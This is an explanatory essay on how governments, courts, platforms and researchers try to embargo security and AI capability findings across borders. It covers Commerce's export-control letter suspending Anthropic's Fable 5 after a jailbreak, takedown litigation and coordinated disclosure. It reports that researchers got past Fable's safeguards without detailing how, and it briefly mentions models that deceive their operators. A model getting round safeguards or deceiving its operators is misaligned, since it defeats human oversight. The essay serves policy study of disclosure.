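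On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent a letter asking whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for identifying emerging technologies. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). An embargo with a vague release condition also leaves people unsure how to get it lifted.

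### The government's defence

Officials mostly defended the letter by pointing to the danger. According to CyberScoop, they reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak Fable within days, foreign adversaries could too. Sacks said the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when the company refused. Another official told Axios that other companies' models hadn't reached the level of Mythos and so didn't pose the same threat.

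Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, answered questions from the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he denied that the decision rested on a phone call and said it was based on the government's own risk evaluation, which he attributed to CAISI. He also said an "is informed" letter doesn't need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

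Speed is an advantage if a danger is immediate, because a normal rule might have taken months, and by then an attacker could have used the jailbreak many times. But the need for speed doesn't establish that the law covered remote access. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS authority over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Lawmakers sometimes pass bills to confirm powers that an agency already has, but BIS's earlier opinions suggest that it didn't have this one.

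Outsiders also can't check Kessler's factual claim, because CAISI was no longer publishing its assessments. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards could still be too weak for a model as capable as Mythos. CAISI's reports might have shown whether this was the case.

No court decided whether the letter was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* recounts. The letter may still deter companies. Kessler told the committee that developers now know BIS can limit the spread of their models if they don't cooperate with the government before release.

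### What the letter means for findings

The letter didn't stop people from discussing the jailbreak. Anthropic outlined the Amazon researchers' technique in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) on the day the letter arrived, and Moussouris described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* while the letter was still in force. Foreigners could read both and learn how the researchers had got past the safeguards, but for 18 days they couldn't try the technique on Fable.

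Shutting down a model is a sensible way to limit a published finding if no other model has the capability, but it does little if many do. According to Anthropic's tests, people could get the same results from Kimi K2.7, which a US export-control letter cannot shut down. Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos within months. The shutdown also stopped foreign evaluators from checking the finding. Britain's AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, but under the letter Anthropic would have needed a licence before AISI could test the model again.

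Commerce might try sending an evaluator a similar letter about a finding. The regulation that Lutnick used applies to any item subject to the export rules, so an unpublished method could qualify if it counts as technology or software. Evaluators who test models before release would be the most exposed, because someone who has signed a confidentiality agreement can't rely on the exclusion for fundamental research. Commerce could then forbid an American evaluator to share the method with a foreign colleague, in a letter that outsiders might never see.

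Commerce would have much less power over the waterworks researcher, who used a public model and signed nothing. A letter might discourage her from sharing the method with her co-author in confidence. But if she posted it on her website, it would count as published, and under the present rules Commerce could no longer require a license for it.

The letter may also change what people report. Amazon's researchers found a weakness, their company told the government, and a day later the product was unavailable worldwide. Developers may respond by giving outside testers less access or insisting on stricter confidentiality. Testers may hesitate to report a minor jailbreak if officials might treat it as a major one. Anthropic has promised to notify the government quickly when it learns of significant jailbreaks, but the company itself will usually judge which ones are significant.

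## Orders against publishers and mirrors abroad

Once the co-author in country B has posted the waterworks paper and a host in country C has copied it, country A can only try to get the copies taken down. To do that through the courts, A has to find the publisher, show that A's law applies to him, obtain an order, and persuade a court abroad to enforce it. If that fails, A can turn to the companies that publishers depend on, such as hosts and search engines.

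### Finding the publisher

The person who runs a mirror may be anonymous or may move, which makes them harder to find than the co-author, whose name is on the paper. Datalink, a distributor that a Canadian company accused of copying its networking device, ignored court orders to stop. According to *Worldwide Removal Order Upheld Against Google*, Datalink cut its connections with British Columbia and kept selling from an unknown location.

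A publisher with a known address can still dispute whether it has properly received an order. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, emailed its demands to 4chan, an American internet forum. 4chan replied that the emails had no legal effect in the United States because they bypassed the two countries' legal assistance treaty, according to the law firm Katten's *Dear Ofcom, Your Case Is Legally Void*.

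A also needs a link between its territory and the publisher. In March 2026 a federal court in California ruled that the broadcaster Dish Network couldn't sustain a copyright suit against a streaming service based in Wales. Bloomberg Law's *Dish Fails to Establish US Ties to UK Streamer’s Alleged Piracy* (2026) reports that the service had only two American subscribers, each for a short time. A host in C that gives a paper away may have no customers in A. A could pass a law covering such hosts anyway, but would still need C's help to enforce it.

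### An order for the whole world

Some courts are willing to make orders that apply worldwide. In *Google Inc. v. Equustek Solutions Inc.* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order requiring Google to remove Datalink's websites from its search results everywhere. Equustek, which was suing Datalink, had sought the order. Google had already removed 345 pages from the results on google.ca, but Datalink moved its products to new pages, and most of its sales were outside Canada.

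Google argued that it wasn't a party to the dispute and that any order should cover only google.ca (Sookman, 2017, *Worldwide de-indexing order against Google upheld by Supreme Court of Canada*). The judges ruled against it seven to two. The majority reasoned that a court with authority over a company can control what it does anywhere in the world if the order wouldn't work otherwise (Law Times, *Injunction with worldwide effect was only to way to protect*). Google could comply easily from where it controlled its search engine, and could ask the court to change the order if a problem arose. The two dissenting judges doubted that the order would achieve much, because buyers could still reach Datalink through other search engines, links and emails.

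At Google's request, a federal court in California then blocked enforcement of the Canadian order in the United States in November 2017. Equustek didn't take part in the case. The judge relied on an American statute that protects internet companies from liability for other people's content, and didn't decide whether the order violated the First Amendment. Google also asked the Canadian courts to cancel the order, but a judge in British Columbia refused in 2018 because the American ruling didn't require Google to violate the order. Google does business in Canada, so it still had good reason to obey.

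An order against the waterworks paper would be harder to justify. The Canadian majority thought hiding a seller's unlawful products barely affected freedom of expression, but a paper about what a model can do is plainly expression.

### Asking a foreign court for help

If the publisher has no assets in A, A has to ask a court in the country where he lives or keeps his money to enforce its order. LICRA, a French anti-racism group, and a union of Jewish students sued Yahoo, an American company, in Paris. In 2000 the court ordered Yahoo to stop French users from reaching auctions of Nazi memorabilia or pay 100,000 francs a day. Yahoo asked a federal court in California to declare the order unenforceable, and in 2001 a judge did so under the First Amendment.

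An appeal court dismissed Yahoo's case in 2006 by six votes to five without deciding the constitutional question. Three of the six judges in the majority thought the French groups had too little connection with California. The other three thought it was too early to rule, partly because nobody had tried to collect the penalty. Yahoo had meanwhile banned most such items from its auctions, but denied that the French order was the reason.

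Treaties offer little help. The 2019 Hague Convention on foreign judgments excludes administrative matters, so Ofcom would have difficulty using it to collect a fine, according to Katten's *A Byrne Storm Is Brewing*. It also excludes interim orders, which a government would seek if it needed to act quickly.

Courts are also often unwilling to enforce another state's penalties or protect its political interests, a problem for governments but not for private companies like Equustek. A developer suing its former evaluator for breach of contract might therefore have more success in a foreign court than a security agency trying to suppress the same document.

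### Orders that stop at the border

Other courts have refused or hesitated to make worldwide orders. In 2016 France's data protection authority, CNIL, fined Google €100,000 for refusing to remove search results worldwide when people used their right under European law to have them hidden. The European Union's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that EU law required removal only within the EU, along with measures to discourage people there from getting around it. The court left national authorities free to order worldwide removal after weighing privacy against freedom of information. France's highest administrative court cancelled the fine in 2020.

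In April 2024 an attacker stabbed a bishop during a livestreamed church service in Sydney. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, who regulates online content, told X Corp to remove 65 posts showing the video. X blocked the posts in Australia, but people elsewhere could still watch the video, and so could Australians with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. A court temporarily ordered X to hide the posts from everyone.

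In May, Justice Geoffrey Kennett refused to extend that order. He reasoned that the law required only reasonable steps, and that these didn't include deciding what people in other countries could see. He also thought an American court would very probably refuse to enforce the order. The commissioner dropped the case in June.

Blocking material in one country makes sense if the harm falls on the person who sees it. Ofcom's age checks are meant to protect British children. According to Ofcom's *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography*, the Online Safety Act doesn't require sites to restrict what people in other countries can see. But someone abroad who reads a method for attacking pumps can use it on a British waterworks. A national block would therefore remove little of the danger and would make the method harder for British defenders to read.

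### Ofcom and 4chan

Ofcom fined 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for failing to provide information under the Online Safety Act. In March 2026 it fined the site another £520,000, mostly for lacking age checks. 4chan had already said it wouldn't pay. Help Net Security's *4chan shrugs off UK regulator, refuses to pay £520,000 in fines* (2026) reports that 4chan's lawyer responded with an AI-generated cartoon of a hamster.

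The forums 4chan and Kiwi Farms had sued Ofcom in Washington, D.C. On 15 September 2026 Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case because Ofcom, as an arm of the British government, is immune from such suits. He wrote that the forums were using American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield" (The Straits Times, *US court dismisses 4chan’s case against Britain’s media regulator*). He didn't decide whether Ofcom's demands violated the First Amendment or whether Ofcom could collect its fines in the United States (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*).

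This protection may be strong. Contreras observed that the forums have no presence abroad, so Ofcom would probably need an American court to collect any money, and that those courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution. Preston Byrne, 4chan's lawyer, quotes these remarks at length in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case* (2026) and calls the dispute effectively over, but the remarks weren't needed for the ruling and don't bind later judges.

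On 20 October Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom would at some point have to accept that it couldn't recover the fines. Companies had paid only two of eleven. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the political website Guido Fawkes, which reported that four of the sites had blocked British users and three had changed nothing.

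Ofcom does better against companies with more to lose in Britain. The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* reports that the three companies challenged its demands for data in London's High Court and lost on 30 October. Even among American platforms generally, Byrne counts only four refusals out of roughly 200 that received orders. All four are his clients, and some of the others may have failed to comply without openly refusing. Still, a foreign order can influence publishers who could probably ignore it. But a single refusal would be enough to defeat an embargo by keeping the waterworks paper online.

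### American shield laws

The SPEECH Act of 2010 stops American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that fall short of First Amendment standards. Congress passed it unanimously, according to R Street's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans*. The Act wouldn't cover the waterworks paper, because the paper doesn't defame anyone.

Two bills before Congress in 2026 would extend the shield to all speech that the First Amendment protects. Cato Institute's *The GRANITE Act* compares them. Both would let Americans sue foreign governments that try to censor them, by making an exception to the immunity that protected Ofcom. Under the GRANITE Act, a court could only declare the foreign order invalid. The HOMEFRONT Act would also allow $25,000 in damages, legal fees and an injunction, but only after a foreign court had imposed a punishment. It would also bar extradition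 over protected speech.

Neither bill had passed by mid-November. GRANITE had one cosponsor in the House and would lapse on 3 January 2027, according to *America Has 46 Days to Draw the Line Against Foreign Censorship* (Ji, 2026), a newsletter that supports the bill. A state version passed Wyoming's House 46 to 12 in February. *Wyoming's GRANITE Act Hints at Global Speech Battle to Come* (Allaire, 2026) points out that a state can tell its own courts to ignore foreign judgments but can't remove a foreign government's immunity under federal law.

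The bills would make less difference to an embargo than their supporters suggest, because American courts already tend to refuse to enforce such judgments. They also wouldn't protect a company's staff and assets abroad, as the Cato Institute acknowledges. They might not cover a working attack program if an American judge decided that the First Amendment didn't protect it. But if either bill passed, a friendly government could be sued for demanding that an American website withhold a finding.

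### Hosts, search engines, domains and payments

If A can't reach the publisher, it may be able to reach a company he depends on. Ofcom can ask a British court to order payment firms and advertisers to stop serving a site, or internet providers to block it. If the site hosts a copy of the waterworks paper, the first order could reduce the site's income, and the second could make the copy harder to reach from Britain.

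| Company | What it can do | How readers can still get the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Delete the copy | From another host |
| Search engine | Remove the page from its results | Through a direct link or another search engine |
| Domain registry or registrar | Switch off the web address | At a new address, or the server's numeric one |
| Payment firm or advertiser | Cut off the site's income | As before, if the site needs little money |
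| Internet provider | Block the site for its customers | With a VPN, or from another country |

The Swiss bank Julius Baer went to court in 2008 to have WikiLeaks's domain name shut off, after the site published documents from the bank's Cayman Islands branch. A judge in California ordered the site's American registrar to disable wikileaks.org. Readers still reached the site through its numeric address and foreign domains, and newspapers told many more people about the documents. The judge reversed his order two weeks later, and the bank dropped its case.

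Payment firms have less power over a paper than over a business, because hosting one PDF costs almost nothing. In 2010 Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks after it published American diplomatic cables. That hurt WikiLeaks financially, but volunteers set up over a thousand mirrors, and the cables stayed online.

One government may help readers get around another's blocks. Allaire reports that the US State Department has set up a website, freedom.gov, to give Europeans access to material their own governments have blocked.

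### *Spycatcher*

Peter Wright, a retired officer of the British security service MI5, wrote *Spycatcher* while living in Tasmania, where British courts could not easily enforce orders against him. Britain sued in Australia in 1985 to stop the book. The next year it obtained injunctions against *The Guardian* and *The Observer*, which had reported some of Wright's allegations.

The book came out in the United States in July 1987. Britain hadn't sued there, because the First Amendment gave it little chance of winning. Travellers could legally bring copies home, since the government thought an import ban wouldn't work. Yet at the end of that month the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, voted three to two to keep the injunctions until a full trial. British newspapers couldn't print the book's contents for more than a year.

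Britain lost in Australia too. Publication went ahead there in October 1987, and in June 1988 the High Court of Australia ruled that it wouldn't enforce a claim that served a foreign government's security interests. That reasoning suggests Britain could have lost even if the book's contents had still been secret.

In October 1988 the Lords refused a permanent injunction, mainly because worldwide publication had left nothing confidential to protect, but they made *The Sunday Times* hand over its profits from an extract it had printed just before the American edition appeared. The European Court of Human Rights ruled on the newspapers' complaints in 1991. By 14 votes to 10, it accepted the injunctions up to 30 July 1987, while the material was still mostly secret. It unanimously held that keeping them after that date had violated freedom of expression.

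The British courts lifted their injunctions about 15 months after the American edition appeared. A paper posted online can reach as many countries in an hour as the book did in that time, so a judge who followed these rulings might have to lift an injunction almost as soon as granting it. The argument for keeping it would be stronger if only a few specialists had downloaded the paper, or if the posted version lacked the prompts.

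### DeCSS

In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a 15-year-old in Norway, posted DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. Within three months, the industry sued people in California for revealing a trade secret, and film studios sued in New York under a law against tools for breaking copy protection.

The studios won in August 2000, when a judge permanently barred *2600*, a hacker magazine, from posting the program or knowingly linking to it. An appeal court agreed in 2001. But an earlier order had already forced the magazine to remove its own copy, and by July 2000 it had responded by collecting nearly 500 links to copies elsewhere. People also printed the code on T-shirts and rewrote it as a haiku.

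The California case went worse for the industry. In 2002 the state's supreme court ruled that it had no jurisdiction over a man in Texas whose website had carried DeCSS, so state borders can limit a court's reach even within one country. In 2004 an appeal court lifted an injunction against another defendant because the program had probably spread too widely to count as a secret. By then, Norwegian courts had acquitted Johansen twice.

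The law did keep DVD-copying products out of American stores. 321 Studios, which sold one, closed in 2004 after losing in court. As with the encryption controls of the 1990s, the law worked better against a company selling a product than against volunteers sharing code.

### Removal under a platform's own rules

A platform can delete a file from its own servers without a court order. Users in every country accept the same terms when they sign up to GitHub, where programmers share code, or Hugging Face, where developers share models and datasets. GitHub can remove an attack script from its site for readers everywhere without a treaty or a judge deciding whose law applies. The First Amendment lets a private company do this, but it bars American officials from threatening a platform to get something removed. Officials may still ask, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2024 in a case brought by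 the National Rifle Association.

In March 2021 a Vietnamese researcher posted code on GitHub that exploited newly patched flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software. GitHub removed it within hours, because many organisations hadn't installed the patch and attackers were already using the flaws. An American court could hardly have acted as fast against someone in Vietnam. But some security researchers complained that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, was protecting its own product. GitHub then revised its rules to say that it allows security research, including exploits, but may restrict material that people are using in ongoing attacks.

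Those rules would help more against a working attack on the pumps than against a paper describing how a model found the flaw. A platform may also act too late. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model trained on offensive posts from the forum, but people had already downloaded it, and copies remained available elsewhere. arXiv, where many AI researchers post papers before peer review, normally keeps earlier versions of a paper online even after the author withdraws it. If the co-author changed his mind, he would have to persuade arXiv's staff to make an exception.

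Platforms cannremove a file shared by torrent, because users download pieces of it directly from each other. After the weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023, Meta got GitHub to remove a tool for downloading them with a copyright notice, but the torrent kept working. A host in another country may have different rules or ignore complaints. Even on one platform, filters that recognise exact copies of a file may miss a reworded version of the method.

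### When removal is worth trying

Removing every copy is very hard, and a determined attacker needs to find only one. If the waterworks paper has 20 mirrors and A has a 90 percent chance of removing each one, the chance of removing them all is 12 percent, assuming each attempt is independent and nobody makes new copies.

Removal can still help against people who won't look very hard. Research on piracy in Britain found that blocking only The Pirate Bay mostly sent its users to other pirate sites, while blocking many sites at once led some users to switch to legal services. Someone idly curious about attacking pumps may similarly give up if the first few links are dead. An attacker with months to spend won't give up, and is probably more dangerous. Removal therefore helps most with material that would let an unskilled person cause harm, such as a script that runs the whole attack.

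A lawsuit can also draw attention to the material. In 2003 Barbra Streisand sued over an aerial photograph of her house that had been downloaded six times, including twice by her own lawyers. Over 420,000 people visited the website in the following month. A government's lawsuit over an AI finding would probably attract more interest. Defense Distributed's gun files also stayed available on other websites through years of litigation.

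A private request to a platform is less likely to have this effect, especially in the first hours, when few people have seen the paper. But secrecy makes a bad decision hard to challenge, and the platform may not keep the request private. GitHub, for instance, publishes many of the takedown notices it receives, usually including the material's original location. Whoever asks for the removal should warn the waterworks the same day, because someone may already have copied the paper.

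## Voluntary embargoes and coordinated disclosure

Software companies and security researchers have kept secrets together across borders for decades, mostly without courts or treaties. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker first and publishes later, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Before this practice, according to Aspen Digital, some researchers published flaws immediately, some companies denied that the flaws existed, and companies often treated the people who reported them as attackers. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has passed reports between finders and makers since 1988.

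### From report to publication

The waterworks researcher could handle the hole in the pump software in five steps:

1. **Report.** She writes privately to the maker, with enough detail to reproduce the flaw, and names the date on which she will publish. If nobody answers, she can ask CERT/CC to try.
2. **Confirmation.** The maker reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is and checks which other products share the faulty code. If other companies use that code, they need to know too.
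3. **Fix.** The maker writes a patch and tests it, sometimes with her help.
4. **Deadline.** If the date arrives and there is no patch, she can publish anyway or agree to an extension.
5. **Publication.** The maker releases the patch with a notice that credits her. She may hold back the technical details for a few more weeks so that waterworks can install it.

The last step can take a long time. Willis (2025), writing for Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, points to a delay, invisible to users, between when a supplier fixes a component and when the companies that build it into their own products ship the fix.

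### The threat of publication

Project Zero gives makers 90 days to patch a flaw. Under its 90+30 policy, which applied from 2021 until November 2026, the team waited 30 days after a timely patch before publishing the details, so if a maker patched on day 47, the team published on day 77. If the maker missed the deadline, the team published the details of the unpatched flaw, though it could allow two more weeks if a patch was nearly ready.

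The threat to publish works only if software makers believe it. In January 2015 Google published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Tech Brew describes the resulting dispute over the 90-day rule. Publishing probably made Windows users less safe for those two days, but it showed other makers that asking for more time might not work.

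A disclosure deadline also works across borders, because publishing a finding embarrasses a foreign company as much as a domestic one, and the researcher doesn't need a court with authority over the company.

Nothing comparable forces the finder to wait, so the system relies on giving cooperative finders public credit and sometimes money. Under *Expanding Transparency*, Google will automatically publish reports that earned $10,000 or more, starting in December 2026. It will wait at least 30 days after the fix before publishing, and finders can choose to remain anonymous.

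Companies and projects that receive early warnings have a different reason to keep quiet, which is that they want to receive future ones. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef, a researcher in Belgium, told the makers of many operating systems about KRACK, a weakness in Wi-Fi encryption. OpenBSD, a project based in Canada, released its patch weeks before the others. Vanhoef had reluctantly agreed to this, but he later announced that OpenBSD would receive future warnings closer to the end of an embargo. This penalty required no court and no expense on his part.

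These incentives do little to restrain someone who wants to sell a flaw to attackers or a researcher who feels cheated. They work best among people who expect to deal with each other again.

### Shorter deadlines

On 13 November 2026 Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days, and it now publishes flaws 90 days after reporting them, whether or not the maker has released a fix. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that language models help attackers find the same flaws during an embargo and work out an attack from a patch almost immediately. The wait will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026).

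With the 120-day rediscovery half-life from the earlier illustration, cutting the wait from 90 days to 30 would raise from 59 to 84 percent the chance that no outsider finds the flaw first. But that helps users only if the maker can write a patch in 30 days. Makers told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers, and that some companies might stop trying to meet the deadline. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, expects maintainers to burn out and give up. The staged schedule addresses the objection to a sudden change better than the concern that companies might stop trying.

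Project Zero also publishes a list of flaws still under embargo. One entry in *Reporting Transparency* (2025) shows that the team reported a flaw in Apple's macOS Frameworks on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January. Readers learn who has to act and by when, but get little help in finding it.

### Spectre and Meltdown

The largest test of a voluntary embargo began on 1 June 2017, when Project Zero told Intel, AMD and Arm about the first of the processor flaws later named Spectre and Meltdown. The flaws let a malicious program read data, such as passwords, from other programs on the same machine. Most modern computers had at least one of them. Chipmakers, cloud companies and operating system makers agreed to publish on 9 January 2018, well past the usual 90-day deadline.

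They kept the full details secret for about seven months, but the repairs drew attention to the flaw. Linux developers work in public, and outsiders noticed them making an unusually large change unusually quickly. In late December an AMD engineer posted a message explaining why his company's chips didn't need the change, which gave readers a strong clue about the flaw. *The Register*, a technology news site, reported it on 2 January. Google and the others published the next day, six days earlier than planned.

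Nobody had to break the embargo for it to fail, because a defence that thousands of people install is hard to hide, and experts could work out from it what it protected against. An AI developer that suddenly blocks a whole category of biology questions may likewise reveal what its evaluators found.

The choice of recipients also caused trouble. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Intel told customers including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba before it told the US government. American officials learned of the flaws from the news. Intel told those companies because they ran machines that needed repairs, but a Chinese intelligence service might have been able to learn about the flaws from them. FreeBSD, a free operating system, heard only in late December, and many smaller cloud companies heard nothing before the news broke. Companies chose recipients partly for their ability to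 help with the repair, which left other defenders exposed.

### China's two-day rule

Chinese regulations on network products that took effect in September 2021 made it harder to decide whom to tell about a flaw before it is public. They restrict publishing flaws and require makers to report a flaw in their own products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. A patch usually takes longer, so officials will often know about the flaw while it can still be exploited. In *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council report, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced ways these reports could reach China's Ministry of State Security, which runs hacking operations.

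On 24 November 2021, a member of Alibaba's cloud security team privately told the Apache Software Foundation about a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in a huge number of programs. The foundation is the American non-profit that maintains Log4j, so reporting the flaw to it followed the usual standards of coordinated disclosure. In December, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the company hadn't reported the flaw to officials promptly.

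Log4j wasn't Alibaba's product, so the two-day reporting duty arguably didn't apply. The regulations only encourage those who find flaws in someone else's product to report them to the ministry. But a company that has seen Alibaba penalized will probably report anyway. The ministry's penalty was much like Vanhoef's, since both cut off a partner's access to information.

### Microsoft's early warnings

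Microsoft sends security companies details of flaws shortly before it releases patches, so that their products can detect attacks from the day of release. In 2012 it expelled a Chinese company, Hangzhou DPTech, from this programme for leaking confidential information.

In May 2025 a Vietnamese researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents, at a contest in Berlin. Microsoft released patches on 8 July, but attackers had begun trying to exploit the flaws the day before. They then got around the patches and broke into hundreds of organisations. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China. Some security experts suspected a leak from the programme because members had received details before the attacks. The timing is consistent with a leak, but the attackers could also have found the flaws themselves.

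Microsoft then changed the rules for members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. These members now get a written description when the patch comes out, rather than demonstration code in advance. This is a sensible precaution even without proof of a leak, because Microsoft can't know what a Chinese member will have to tell officials. But it delays protection for that member's customers.

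### The Cyber Resilience Act

Europe now has a reporting duty as well. *Policy Pulse* (2026) dates the start of reporting under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act to 11 September 2026, with a 24-hour limit for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The duty covers companies anywhere that sell connected products or software in the EU. The maker sends an early warning to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, then a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. The national team normally passes the information to its counterparts in other member states where the product is sold, but can delay this on security grounds.

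The European duty is much narrower than the Chinese one. If the waterworks researcher tells the pump maker about a flaw that nobody is exploiting, the maker doesn't have to report it to European authorities. The duty starts when the maker learns of an attack, by which time at least one adversary already knows about the flaw. Even so, more than 50 security experts warned in 2023, while the law was in draft, that governments might use the reports for spying and that a collection of unpatched flaws would attract hackers.

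Under both laws, people whom the finder didn't choose also learn of the finding. Suppose three people in each of the EU's 27 national response teams read a report, and each has a 1 percent chance of leaking it. The chance that nobody leaks it is 44 percent. Real teams may be much more careful, and they need the warning to protect hospitals and power companies. Even if nothing leaks, a government can use a finding against someone else.

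None of these duties was written with AI capability findings in mind. A Chinese software company that receives the researcher's prompts might have to report any flaw they reveal in its own product. It is less clear that it would have to report the general finding that a model can discover such flaws, but it may do so anyway if it expects officials to react as they did to Alibaba.

### Project Glasswing

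On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave the model to 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations to find and repair flaws in important software. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reported that more than 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched that day.

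Anthropic kept the flaws secret and restricted the model, but it published its finding about the model's capability. It reported that Mythos had turned flaws in Firefox into 181 working attacks, compared with two for Anthropic's previous best model. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* repeats these figures. Defenders learned that they should prepare, but other developers and attackers also learned what to aim for.

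Partners at first worked under confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic said the partners had requested. In May Anthropic loosened the terms so partners could share findings outside the programme. Quartz (2026) reports that this followed pressure from lawmakers and others who thought the restrictions disadvantaged smaller organisations. Representative Josh Gottheimer had written that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about urgent risks. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* names regulators in Australia, Britain, the euro area and Asia among those following the findings.

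Anthropic also reports flaws that its own staff and contractors find using Claude. The table compares Anthropic's timetable with those of Project Zero and OpenAI. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) sets no deadline by default because complex flaws may need longer cooperation.

| Who reports the flaw | Deadline in late 2026 | Planned change |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from 2 February 2027, then 30 from 3 January 2028 |
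| Anthropic | 90 days | For reports from 1 January 2027, 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for others |
| OpenAI | None by default in its 2025 policy | None in that policy |

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets new deadlines with many exceptions. Anthropic may allow 14 more days if a maintainer is making progress, and aims for a seven-day deadline if attackers are already using the flaw. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic will try going through an outside coordinator. Anthropic will generally wait 30 days after a patch before publishing full technical details.

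Repairs have lagged far behind the reports. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight, according to its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Some reports were too recent for a patch, and maintainers don't always announce one. But Anthropic had already acknowledged in May that some maintainers were asking it to slow down. Many of them are volunteers, who don't have more time to write patches when the deadline is tighter.

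Anthropic has been less strict about deadlines than Project Zero. Soon after the dashboard opened, the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings that were still unpublished after 90 days. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reported that Anthropic was allowing another 30 days for overdue flaws of high or critical severity. The extra time helps overworked maintainers and is probably safer for users in the short term, but it also gives a slow company less reason to take the next deadline seriously.

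AI tools can weaken an embargo while people are still fixing the flaw it covers. In a mailing-list discussion that Greg Kroah-Hartman joined, another participant worried about maintainers pasting embargoed details into public AI services. If the operator of such a service trains a model on those conversations, the model might help a later user find the flaw.

### Proving a secret without revealing it

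Anthropic uses cryptographic hashes to show that it has findings it can't yet publish. A hash function turns a document of any length into a string of fixed length. The same document always produces the same string, changing one letter produces a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from its string or to make a second document that produces the same string.

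Suppose the waterworks researcher writes her finding in a document m and adds a long random string r. She calculates

$$c = H(m \,\|\, r)$$

where H is the hash function and the bars mean that she joins the two pieces together. She publishes c, which reveals nothing useful. When the embargo ends, she publishes m and r, and anyone can repeat the calculation. If the result is c, she must have had the document when c appeared.

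The random string matters most for short findings. If she hashed only a test score between 0 and 100, a reader could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched.

Anthropic first pointed readers to hashes in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), and its public ledger had 7,349 of them by November. Before Anthropic reports a flaw to a maintainer, the ledger shows only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the severity after the report, then the project and the type of flaw when the disclosure period ends. Withdrawn entries stay visible, which makes it harder to publish thousands of guesses and quietly delete the wrong ones.

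Anthropic takes the dates from its own records and notes that they can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash. An outsider can therefore rely only on the day the hash became public, for instance in an archived copy of the page. A hash also can't show that a finding is correct, because a researcher can hash a false claim too.

Hashes could remove one reason to publish capability findings early, because a researcher who fears that a rival will get the credit can prove later that she had the result first. An evaluator could also commit to its score before a developer releases a model, so that nobody could pressure it to change the score afterwards. Neither use requires the two sides to share a legal system.

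### Reporting a dangerous capability

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar process for AI capabilities that people can use for harm as well as good. Finders, such as developers and independent researchers, would report evidence of these capabilities to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to defenders, meaning agencies and companies that could respond, giving them as much time as possible before the public learned of the capability.

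Their proposal would also have developers open a channel for outside researchers and prepare plans for responding to a report. The government would name a lead agency for each type of danger, because a warning about a model that deceives its operators currently has no obvious recipient. In one of their two examples, evaluators find before release that a model is good at hacking, and the government and the developer use the model to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Project Glasswing later took a similar approach, with a company choosing the defenders.

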